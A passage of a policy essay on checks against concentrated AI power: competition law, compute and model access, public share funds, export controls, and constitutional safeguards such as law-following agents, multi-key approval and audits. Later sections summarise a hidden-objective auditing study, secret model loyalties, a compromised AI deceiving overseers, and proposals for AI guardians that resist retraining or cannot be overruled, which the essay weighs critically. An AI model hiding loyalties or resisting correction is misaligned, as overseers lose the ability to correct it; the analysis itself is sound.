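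Google has appealed, telling the Wall Street Journal that the decisions would expose people's search histories without sufficient anonymisation and weaken security on Android (*Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*, republished by Hindustan Times). The privacy risk is real. In 2006 the internet company AOL published millions of searches with the names removed, and reporters identified one user from her searches. The Commission has set out several layers of anonymisation and lets Google assess the risks before releasing data, which protects users but also gives Google opportunities to delay.

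Fines can reach 10% of a company's annual global revenue, or 20% for repeat offences. Google's two fines in July, for other breaches, totalled €890 million, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). That is well under 1% of its parent company's revenue, so Google might still find it profitable to break the rules.

Cloud computing is the next target. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) proposed in June to designate both companies' cloud services as gatekeepers, even though neither meets the thresholds. The Commission argued that customers find it costly to leave and increasingly choose a cloud for its AI tools. Amazon replied, in ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*, that competition is healthy and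 that another EU law, the Data Act, already covers the cloud. Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google's growing cloud business. As of November 30, the final decision was still weeks away, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*.

Even then, the existing duties may not fit. A menu of browsers helps someone who has just bought a phone, but not a hospital that has built its records system on one company's cloud. The Commission is investigating this too, and Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* notes that the Commission might be able to adjust the cloud duties without a new law.

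The European Commission has not yet designated any company as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act on the basis of its chatbot. In April it said it would consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants under the Act. ChatGPT had more than 159 million EU users at the end of March, over three times the Act's user threshold. The tougher rules ChatGPT received on August 31 came from the Digital Services Act, a separate law that deals with harmful content (AFP's *ChatGPT Becomes First AI Chatbot To Face Tougher EU Rules* (2026)).

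The European Commission's *DMA Review* offers some evidence that the Act works. Small browsers and search engines have gained users in France and Germany, and people on a new messaging service can exchange messages with WhatsApp users. But the Commission is judging its own law, and none of its examples involves a gatekeeper close to losing its position. Other companies complain that gatekeepers sidestep their duties under the Act.

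The Act is also slow. Google has had to comply since March 2024, but the changes to Android are not due until 40 months later. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimated, it will have grown more than a hundredfold over those 40 months. Regulators working at this speed can stop Google from using Android to favour its own assistant, but they could not keep up with an intelligence explosion.

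A clear sign of failure would be if nearly all Android users still relied on Google's assistant a few years from now, even though rivals did as well in independent tests.

### Mergers, break-ups and an AI bust

Merger control lets regulators stop a leading company from buying the companies that might displace it. But the leader can get many of the same benefits by hiring a rival's staff and licensing its technology. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Britain's competition authority decided that this counted as a merger but allowed it. If the number of leading independent developers keeps falling while regulators see few mergers to review, companies are probably using such deals to avoid review.

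A break-up can separate businesses that strengthen each other. A cloud company that also develops AI has reason to give its own models the best chips and charge rival developers more. If the two businesses had different owners, the cloud company would gain nothing from favouring one developer.

Unlike an oil company's oil fields, an AI developer's models can be copied, so if the developer were split in two, both successors could keep every model. They would start as equals and immediately compete for the same customers. But each would have only part of the original company's chips and researchers, so a foreign rival that had not been split might overtake them both. Break-ups also take time. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in November 1974, and the company split up in January 1984.

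Regulators may have much less time if the AI boom collapses. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the American railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the financial panic of 1893, railroads with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. The financier J. P. Morgan and others reorganised and combined many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track, which left far fewer people setting rates.

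By one estimate, the AI boom will take a larger share of US output than the railroad boom did. In Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*, Ethan Zuckerman notes that the United States spent 2.24% of its output each year on railroads between 1870 and 1890. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects data centres to take 3.63% a year from 2025 to 2032.

In a bust, a developer that had borrowed to buy chips might be unable to repay its lenders, and a richer competitor could buy its data centres cheaply. Competition law might allow this, because regulators in the United States and Europe can approve a harmful merger if the company for sale would otherwise close and no better buyer exists. Regulators could find other buyers in advance, or a government could buy the chips for public use. Bailouts would also benefit large companies, and in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges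 policymakers to prepare to refuse them.

An AI bust could also help newcomers. Telephone companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and after the crash, internet companies could use it cheaply. AI start-ups could similarly benefit from cheap chips if the incumbents did not buy all the chips first.

### Computing power and access to models

Governments can reduce the leaders' advantage in hardware by buying chips and lending them out. In January 2024, the United States began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers free computing time. Such programmes maintain knowledge and skills outside the big companies, but they seldom create a competitor. A $2 billion fund divided equally among 1,000 projects would give each $2 million, a thousandth of the cost of the $2 billion training run in the earlier example. If the fund instead gave everything to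 one challenger, officials would have to choose which one. If the cost of the largest runs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a fund that could pay for a whole run today would cover little more than 1% of one five years from now.

Publishing a model's weights helps followers more directly, because anyone with enough chips can then run the model, study it and build on it. The developer can't later raise the price or cut off a customer it dislikes, so open weights appeal to governments that fear depending on a foreign company. But open release is voluntary, and a company that publishes its models to attract users while it is behind may stop once it takes the lead. A growing lag between open and closed models on private tests would be an early warning.

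A government could require developers to publish each model six months after they began using it. This would limit how many months rivals were behind, but the gap in capability could still grow if progress sped up.

Guaranteed access would let developers keep their weights but oblige them to sell access to their models to everyone on equal terms. In 1912, the US Supreme Court ordered a group of railroads that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis to admit other railroads on similar, reasonable terms. In Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), Wheeler calls for non-discriminatory access to the essential inputs of AI. He points out that when OpenAI changed how programs connect to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced expensive rewrites.

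Cotra's proposal goes further by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. It targets the use of unreleased AI to build better AI, which is the advantage most likely to compound. But if developers could still forbid customers to build competing models, guaranteed access would protect banks and hospitals while doing little for rival developers. A company could also technically comply while charging an enormous price or serving outsiders slowly. Inspectors would need to compare the models a company's own researchers use with those it sells, and the computing power that researchers and customers each get.

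### Spreading ownership

None of these policies would spread the ownership of AI companies. A yearly wealth tax could stop the largest fortunes from outgrowing the rest, but collecting it in cash is awkward because nobody knows exactly what a private company is worth and its owners may have little cash.

A government could take shares instead. Suppose every large AI company had to issue new shares equal to 2% of its existing ones each year and give them to a public fund. After n years the fund would own

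1 − 1/1.02^n

of each company, which is about a third after 20 years and half after 35. No one would have to value the companies, and if they became enormously profitable, the public would share in the profits automatically.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil money since 1982. Politicians have often reduced the payment, but none has abolished it. In Sweden, the trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed in the 1970s that large companies hand over new shares worth 20% of their profits to funds run by unions. A much weaker version began in 1984, and a new government abolished it in the early 1990s. Alaska's fund may have outlasted Sweden's because every resident receives money from it and company owners don't risk losing control to it.

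Owning half of every AI company would give a government great power over the economy. The government could avoid this by taking non-voting shares, or by putting the shares in citizens' own accounts. Non-voting shares would spread the income but leave control with those who already have it. At Anthropic, for example, the founders already hold a majority of the votes, although other shareholders supplied much of its money.

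A public fund can limit the growth of private fortunes without making any company easier to displace. If the fund succeeded, the richest families' share of wealth would stop rising. But if ministers began choosing the companies' managers, the fund would have moved concentrated power from private owners to the government.

### Export controls and shared benefits

Governments have done more to hold rival countries back than to help them catch up. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls target hardware, where the American lead is wider than in models. They work slowly because Chinese companies can still use the chips they bought earlier. American policy has also been unsteady. In April 2025, the government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then reversed that decision in July.

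People who worry about concentrated power can reasonably disagree about these controls. According to nonplus, an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI is one of the two most likely routes to control by a tiny group, and chip controls make that less likely. But Davidson thinks a US-led bloc could outgrow the rest of the world by extending the same controls. They protect the democracies from being overtaken but weaken the main outside check on the leading democracy. A government that wanted only to preserve a balance would relax the controls as its lead grew, but American policy contains no rule for doing so.

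Restricting one source of advantage can also lead rivals to put more effort into others. Chinese developers who could not buy enough chips under American export controls rented them in Southeast Asia, trained on the outputs of American models and found ways to use less computing power. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gained customers who would have preferred Nvidia. If the lag between Chinese and American models stays the same while the gap in chips widens, the controls are not achieving much.

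In Sytsma's model, a leader can also stay ahead despite a rule that limits it. In the "flywheel" case with plentiful hardware, the lead closes only if the product of two effects, learning from use (β) and the pull of better technology on deployment (ρ), falls below 0.04. Both start at 0.9, so if a rule halves β, the product is still about 0.4 and the lead keeps growing. A rule on β alone would have to cut it by 95% to close the lead, while separate rules on β and ρ would have to cut each by about 78%. If AI research reinforced itself, no cut to β or ρ would be enough, and a policy would have to slow the leader's research or speed up copying.

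Proposals to share AI's benefits try to make a lead less threatening without removing it. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that AI companies promise now to give away part of any future profits above an extraordinary level. A company might accept because the promise costs little while such profits look unlikely. The promise would be hard to enforce, though, because a company that earned a few percent of the world's income might be able to ignore it, as the elite in Acemoglu's model can ignore its promises.

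Money would also make poorer countries richer without making them harder to dominate. To challenge the leader, a country would need chips on its own territory and models that nobody could switch off. India showed the risk of that kind of sharing in May 1974, when it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

### When wide access spreads dangerous capabilities

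The same danger is the main objection to policies that help everyone catch up. Bostrom set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing electricity through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists had no guarantee in advance that making one would be so difficult.

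Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in some basic ways. At present, no state can reliably stop small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, no world authority can solve the worst problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom does not claim to have proved this, but it is plausible enough to count against publishing every model.

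Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a one in 10,000 chance of using it for a catastrophic attack in a given year, independently of the others. With five holders, the chance of at least one attack that year is 0.05%. With 100,000 holders, it is more than 99.99%. A few years at that level of risk could do more harm than a monopoly.

In the same calculation, having twenty holders instead of five raises the chance of an attack only to 0.2%. Power can be contestable if twenty well-guarded developers in different countries have the best models, even if nobody can download them. For the most dangerous capabilities, helping a few strong challengers is therefore much safer than open release. But more rivals might race each other and take less care, which could raise the risk per developer.

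Another reply is to give defenders a head start, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. If open models arrive about four months later, defenders have that long to find and repair flaws. The researcher Helen Toner calls such a period an adaptation buffer. A head start works better for software, which engineers can often repair within days, than for biology, where a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. It also lets the leading company choose who counts as a defender, and the company could leave out its competitors.

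Developers can also remove dangerous material from training before they publish a model. When Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement. One likely reason is that finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing good software, so a developer can't remove the first ability without damaging the second.

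Removal may work better for biology, where an attacker needs specialised facts that most users never need. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model otherwise performed normally and resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in. But it could still use such information if someone supplied it in a question.

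Bostrom's own remedies would threaten contestability more than closed models do. He discusses much stronger global governance and surveillance that is thorough enough to stop any individual from carrying out an attack, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse both. A narrower policy would restrict only models that gave serious help with weapons of mass destruction and leave the rest open. But a model that can speed up AI research may also be good at designing weapons. Governments would then have to leave the most valuable models with a few developers, and outsiders would need some other way to stop those developers from abusing the models.

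## Keeping those in power removable: divided authority over AI

If only a few organisations hold the strongest AI models, everyone else depends on limits to what those organisations may do with them. Democracies already limit what armies, police and presidents may do, but factors not written into any constitution have always helped maintain those limits.

Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, and the special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out. Within about three hours, 190 legislators had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

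The constitution let the Assembly end martial law, but legislators could hardly have voted if soldiers had emptied the chamber first. Obedient machines might have sealed the building within minutes. Courts and elections also rely on people who can refuse and on work that takes long enough for others to notice. A judge who orders a prisoner's release needs a jailer to open the cell. Removing a million opponents from the electoral roll by hand would occupy many clerks for many weeks, and any clerk might call a newspaper.

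In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar said that keeping existing checks would not be enough, and that countries would need new ones designed for AI workers that can be loyal to one person. Nora Ammann of ARIA, a British research agency, who has discussed the subject with Hadshar on Forethought's podcast, thinks the main general cause of the danger is that older checks are being undermined. Part of the problem is that the checks support one another. A president risks more by defying a court if newspapers report it and officials can refuse to help him.

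One objection to new checks is that a leader able to break the old rules can also break the new ones. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone, that some would be hard to abandon once they worked well, and that he might never consider a takeover without a clear opportunity. A safeguard can also help by making a takeover slow and visible, provided that someone can still respond.

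### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in government should obey their superiors only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Human agents already work under a similar rule. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a review of the proposal, the law of agency assumes that people who act for others keep their own duty to obey the law. An accountant who falsifies the books is not excused because his employer told him to do it. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place similar duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to build agents that fulfil them.

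Earlier proposals for making AI obey the law often involved translating a few legal rules into computer code, but words such as "reasonable" are hard to code. Current models can read statutes and past cases in ordinary language, and future agents could consult a lawyer about hard cases. Building in obedience to the law matters most for AI used in government, because punishment afterwards is unreliable there. Legal immunity often protects officials and the state, and after an illegal act such as cancelling an election, there may be no independent prosecutor left.

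An AI agent would still need to know whose reading of the law to follow. Suppose a president orders it to arrest an opposition leader and attaches an opinion from his own lawyers saying that emergency powers allow it. If the agent trusts the president's lawyers, it will make the arrest, but if it always waits for a court, it might hold up an evacuation during a flood. One compromise would be to carry out disputed orders only if a court could undo their effects later. The agent could then close a road for a week, but it might have to refuse to close parliament for that long, because doing so could decide who governs.

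Leaders can also change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. The Nazis had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber. An AI that followed the latest statute would then have obeyed the cabinet's decrees. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to obey core constitutional law as well, but the German constitution of the time allowed a two-thirds majority to override it, and the Nazis obtained one. An agent could have refused to obey the decrees only if it had judged the vote unlawful because of the arrests.

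O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them government power. A legislature could enforce this by refusing to pay for agents that had not passed an independent test. Leading developers already instruct their agents to follow the law, but the companies write those instructions themselves and can change them. Much of the rest of the proposal is still being researched, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, treat law-following AI as a field that is still taking shape.

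Customers are unlikely to enforce the rule themselves. In 1994, the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that society has not rejected them.

A president who disliked law-following agents could try to buy others, as the Pentagon could when Anthropic refused its terms. If a law bound every supplier, he would have to get it repealed, defy it openly or find engineers willing to retrain the models. Each of these takes time and involves people who might refuse. The protection would be much weaker if the government already had the models' weights and obedient AI engineers to alter them.

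### Three keys out of five

Requiring several people's consent would make dangerous uses of AI harder to abuse. Suppose an army's AI systems can operate inside the country only if three of five key holders approve. The holders might be the president, the head of the army, a senior judge, the speaker of the legislature and the leader of the opposition. If each has a 10% chance of being corruptible, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are is

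10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. With a single key holder it would be 10%.

Key holders can also block uses that the country needs. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency or refusing for a bad reason. The table shows how the two risks change with the number of approvals required.

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that misuse can go ahead | Chance of blocking a legitimate use |
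|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders to approve each use is safer than relying on a single holder, both for preventing misuse and for allowing legitimate uses, 10% of which a single holder would block. But if hostility between parties raised each holder's chance of refusing a legitimate use to 30%, the group would block about 16% of legitimate uses.

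Poland suffered under a rule close to the one in the bottom row. From the middle of the seventeenth century, any one member of its parliament could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers found they could paralyse the country by bribing a single deputy. Poland abolished the rule in 1791, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided up the whole country.

AI would not necessarily prevent deadlock. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, describes an experiment in which AI agents with different goals had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing of substance.

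Part of the answer is to require the key holders' consent only where delay does less harm than misuse. Using armed machines against a country's own citizens can usually wait an hour for three signatures, but there is no time to collect them before shooting down a missile, so the key holders would have to approve the rules for missile defence in advance.

The 0.9% figure also depends on the holders being independent. Suppose all five ask the same AI system whether an emergency is real, and a plotter has compromised it. They might then all approve in good faith, and the protection would disappear. If there is a 5% chance that someone has compromised the shared system and that it would deceive them all, the overall risk is

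0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 5.8%.

Most of that risk comes from the shared system, and adding more key holders would not remove it. Advice from several suppliers' models would help, though two models could share a hidden flaw if one was trained on the other's outputs.

Appointments can destroy independence too. A president who can replace three holders with loyal followers controls three keys himself, and the risk returns to roughly the 10% chance that he is corrupt. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) suggests that AI could help a leader build such a following by producing new elites who owe their success to him, giving him more freedom to act against established insiders. Kaire's main example is China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees AI.

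Existing military rules mostly divide control among subordinates. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must act together to launch, but the president alone can order a nuclear attack. In January 2023, the US Department of Defense updated a directive that required senior officials, all of whom worked for the president, to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These rules guard against a rogue officer or a careless designer, but they give courts and opposition parties no share of control.

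Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Software could enforce part of this by requiring secret codes that the leader does not have. He could still arrest the people who have them, but he would need police or soldiers to do it before he controlled the military AI, and they could refuse.

### Equal advice for legislatures, courts and opposition parties

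Hadshar wants legislatures and courts to have excellent AI so that the executive is not the only branch with it, and would also give investigative journalists the best models. A legislative committee could then use its own system to search a 5,000-page defence contract for clauses that let the president change whom the machines obey.

The United States has a precedent for giving the legislature its own experts. In 1974, during a fight with President Richard Nixon over spending, Congress created the Congressional Budget Office so that it would no longer depend on the president's budget figures. The office still checks those figures. Congress also had an office that advised it on technology, but closed it in 1995 to save money.

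A majority that supports the president may not want to investigate him. Opposition parties would therefore need a right to AI access that the majority could not withdraw. Germany's constitution already gives the minority a similar right to inquiries, since a quarter of the members can force parliament to set up an investigating committee.

Such access would do less good if the supplier could alter the advice. *Building Political Superintelligence* asks what would happen if someone told an AI agent to file a complaint against the company that made it. The company controls the agent and could make it put the company's interests first. A parliament could reduce this danger by running its own copy of a model on computers that neither the supplier nor the executive controlled. An open-weight model would provide a useful second opinion even if it were a few months behind the leading models.

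If members of Congress defer to a president because they fear losing their seats, better information from AI will not make them oppose him. In Dartmouth's *Checks and Balances In the U.S. Body Politic* (2026), the columnist David French said that the presidency had "broken through all of its bounds" and that the judiciary was the last branch really standing. AI could still help a judge or a journalist who was already willing to act. Hadshar warns that tools that help citizens coordinate could also help people planning a coup.

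### Audits, whistleblowers and secret use

Independent auditors could look for secret loyalties before a government relied on a model. Forethought says they should examine the model itself, its training data and the code that trained it. A 2025 experiment supports this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it. A real plotter might hide a loyalty more carefully, especially if they knew the auditors' methods.

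It also matters who controls the auditors. Hadshar points out that checking models for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup but could strengthen an abusive government. She imagines a well-meaning company that hides a switch in its models to turn them off if the government misuses them. Auditors would find the switch and have it removed. It would be better if the company said openly which orders its models will refuse and the legislature wrote those refusals into the contract. Auditors could then check that the refusals still worked and report to the legislature and courts as well as to ministers.

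Legislation has begun to cover some of this. A California law enacted in September 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company that earns billions. The law does not require independent audits. It defines catastrophe by deaths and damage to property, so the head of a company could comply while making models loyal to himself.

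The European Union's AI Act goes further on enforcement, allowing fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. Developers who signed its code of practice in 2025 agreed, with some exceptions, to let independent evaluators test their riskiest models. But the Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, where a secret loyalty would be most dangerous.

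Whistleblowers can report what auditors miss. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but contracts can stop others from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

Protecting employees achieves little once AI has replaced them. A company head with an obedient AI workforce could give it orders that no colleague knows about. Companies could require AI systems to report certain orders to an outside inspector, but the inspector might get too many false alarms to investigate. If a company's systems handled a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, the inspector would receive 100 false reports daily. A simpler rule would require several people from different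 teams to take part in training every major model.

To limit secret internal use of AI, Forethought wants developers to share information about their models' abilities, the instructions their models are given, and how they use their computing power. It also wants security strong enough to stop a company's senior executives from using model versions that lack safeguards. So far, the strictest limits on internal use have mostly been voluntary ones, such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models.

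Some companies publish "constitutions" describing how their models should behave. *Building Political Superintelligence* objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it at any time. The essay suggests that if its competitors accepted the same terms, a company could agree to let outside reviewers halt its work, since no company would then fall behind by going first. But a single competitor that refused could release all the others from their promises, so a government would probably have to make the terms compulsory.

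### AI as a fourth centre of power

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that society should treat some AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and companies. They do not mean that these systems are conscious or should have legal personhood. In their account, a system counts as an actor when others must plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it.

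One example is the algorithm that set exam grades in Britain in August 2020, after the exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It marked down many students from disadvantaged schools. Students protested, and within days ministers returned to the grades that teachers had proposed. The students could contest the decision because each knew what grade to expect. People watched by a secret police algorithm would have nothing to compare its judgements with.

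Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would combine local and central checks to keep the four centres of power in balance. Communities could refuse an AI system in their area, and an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. National oversight bodies could subpoena documents. AI would be barred from some decisions, perhaps including criminal sentences, and governments would build public AI so that they did not depend entirely on companies.

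Expiry dates may be the most useful of these against a determined leader, because they require the leader, rather than opponents, to win a vote. In 2019, both houses of Congress voted to end the national emergency that President Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities it needed to override his veto. If the emergency had been set to expire after 60 days unless Congress renewed it, Trump would have had to win a vote to keep it in place. A leader could ignore an expiry date, but he would be breaking the law from a known day, so soldiers, judges and suppliers would know when to stop cooperating.

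The fourth-power idea can also mislead. If every AI system in the ministries obeys the president, AI strengthens the executive instead of balancing the state. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that their proposals assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, so they offer little help where a leader already ignores the courts. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. To prevent this, they propose keeping the central bodies small and giving them a lot of authority, but this would make those bodies more valuable for a president to capture.

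### Strengthening local government

The economist Roger Myerson, who won a Nobel prize for work on designing institutions, favours building up power outside the capital. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be present to look after something local. In the twentieth century, the electric transmission of information helped create vast numbers of networking jobs in large organisations. Myerson thinks the educated middle class who filled these jobs may have helped democracy spread.

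AI could reverse this, because it can learn from records of what networkers receive and what they send back. Large organisations would then need fewer networkers. Myerson fears a world of even larger organisations directed by fewer people. He argues that countries should reinforce the local foundations of their political institutions, and he also suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education.

Myerson was making the case for local government before he became concerned about AI. *Outlook for democracy and democratic institutions* (Myerson, 2021) calls independently elected local governments the essential elements of civil society. In the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Conversation with Roger Myerson* (2025), he discusses Ukraine's decentralisation reforms and argues that local democracy holds democracies together. Before she runs for national office, a mayor with her own budget can show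 voters that she governs well. She also has staff whom the president did not appoint, and many of them do caretaking work that computers cannot do remotely.

Turkey shows both the value and the limits of this protection. Ekrem İmamoğlu, an opposition politician, narrowly won Istanbul's mayoral election in March 2019. The election authorities annulled the result, but he won the repeat by about 800,000 votes and became one of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's strongest rivals. Police arrested him in March 2025, days before his party confirmed him as its presidential candidate. City government had given the opposition a leader who could win elections, but the national government controlled the police and prosecutors.

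Local governments would be harder to overpower if they kept their own police, tax revenue and computer systems. A city whose water, payroll and emergency services all ran on software licensed through the national government could lose them if the president ordered the supplier to cut the city off. Running separate systems would cost more, and small towns might have to share them. But a president who wanted to shut down services in a hundred cities would have to overcome many operators instead of one, and some would probably warn the others.

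## Whether AI systems should guard the political order

A usurper who could make himself irremovable would have to succeed only once, so key holders, auditors and mayors would have to stop every attempt to seize power. If the chance of a successful attempt each year stays above some fixed level greater than zero, they will eventually fail. Some people conclude that AI should defend the political order instead.

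The blogger Scott Alexander argued for a version of this in October 2026. He separates two views that he thinks critics confuse. "Successionists" want AI systems to replace humans as rulers, even at humans' expense, which he considers very bad. "Handoverists" put human interests first but think that AI systems in authority might serve those interests well. Alexander finds the second view plausible. He compares government to rubbish collection, a service that people would gladly automate if robots did it better.

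### From soldiers to presidents

Alexander's weakest proposal concerns an army in which machines have replaced soldiers who believed in democracy. A president who alone commands these machines can stage a coup whenever he likes. If he needs the consent of the speaker of the legislature and the military chiefs, they can agree to share power among themselves. Alexander considers making a majority of voters sign every military order, but doubts that anyone would set this up.

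Alexander would instead train AI soldiers to be loyal to democracy. A government could retrain or replace ordinary law-following AI, but these soldiers would have to resist both. He calls the idea "Kemalist", after Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. The Turkish army long regarded itself as the republic's protector.

Alexander next proposes letting an AI run for president. He imagines a future version of Claude that cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and agrees with the reader more than any human candidate does, and he asks whether the reader would vote for it. A stronger proposal gives every citizen an AI representative trained on their political views. It would negotiate and vote as the citizen would with more time and knowledge, and the citizen could overrule it. Alexander also considers a superintelligence with godlike intelligence and benevolence. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting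 in the Face of Glaude*, quotes the only instruction he thinks people would need to give it: "Please arrange the universe as you see fit."

A guardian that only blocks seizures of power would do nothing in most years, and it would not set taxes or run hospitals. People could write down in advance much of what it should refuse to do, such as closing parliament or arresting a candidate without a court order. An AI president, by contrast, would make contested decisions every day that no list could settle beforehand.

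Human guardians of a political order have found it hard to limit themselves to blocking threats to it. Turkish officers overthrew the elected government of Prime Minister Adnan Menderes in 1960, and he was hanged the next year. After another coup in 1980, the generals dissolved the political parties and oversaw the writing of a new constitution. The military let elections resume each time, but it had decided which kinds of politics to allow.

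AI soldiers might have no careers to protect or grudges to settle, but there would still be pressure to give them more power. Alexander himself imagines honest AI guardians serving under corrupt politicians who win elections with AI-written propaganda, and asks whether it would then be tempting to let the guardians rule.

### The guardian dilemma

If a president or parliament can order an AI guardian to stand down, a usurper can capture that office and give the order. If nobody can, the guardian holds power that no one can contest, and nobody can correct a mistake in its design.

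Suppose a guardian that people can overrule has a 0.5% risk of capture each year, while one that they cannot overrule has a 10% risk of containing a serious error from the start. After about 21 years, the cumulative risk of capture exceeds 10%, so someone who thinks in centuries might prefer the guardian that nobody can overrule. But if better safeguards cut the annual risk of capture by a tenth every year, the cumulative risk would never exceed about 5%, and the guardian that people can overrule would remain the safer choice. Nobody knows either figure, and the risk of a serious error would be especially hard to estimate before it was too late to change the design.

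Alexander replies that democracies already entrust their survival to soldiers, and that AI soldiers would only make this harder to reverse. But human armies replace their members every generation, and their officers disagree. When President Yoon sent troops to South Korea's parliament in 2024, many of them hesitated, each for his own reasons. If one AI model controlled every unit, a single misreading of the constitution would affect the whole army at once.

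A country could make its AI guardian slow to replace instead of irreplaceable. Sweden changes its constitution through two parliamentary votes with a general election in between. Under a similar rule, parliament could vote to retrain the guardian, but the change would take effect only if a newly elected parliament confirmed it. A usurper with a majority today would have to win another election while the guardian still protected his opponents. But an honest government would also have to wait, perhaps for years, to correct a dangerous error in the guardian.

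### Protecting elections but not their results

A guardian might do least harm if its only task were to ensure that elections took place and losers left office. Voters could then dismiss bad governments, as Popper wanted, and reverse almost any policy. Goldstein and Salib point out that voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the incumbents out, without knowing the best policy in advance.

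The guardian would still have to decide what to do if voters chose a party that might abolish elections. The Algerian army faced this problem in January 1992, when an Islamist party was about to win a parliamentary election. The army cancelled the second round, and tens of thousands of people died in the civil war that followed. An AI guardian might do better by letting the winners govern and refusing only an order to cancel the next election. The Algerian generals had less reason to wait because a new government could have dismissed them, a danger the AI would not face if no government could quickly retrain it.

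Many incumbents keep holding elections but prosecute a rival or put pressure on newspapers. In Istanbul, for example, police and prosecutors arrested the mayor under formal charges. An AI guardian that ignored such cases might protect elections that the opposition could not win. If it intervened, it would have to judge criminal evidence and media ownership, which would give it something like the role of a supreme court, backed by military force.

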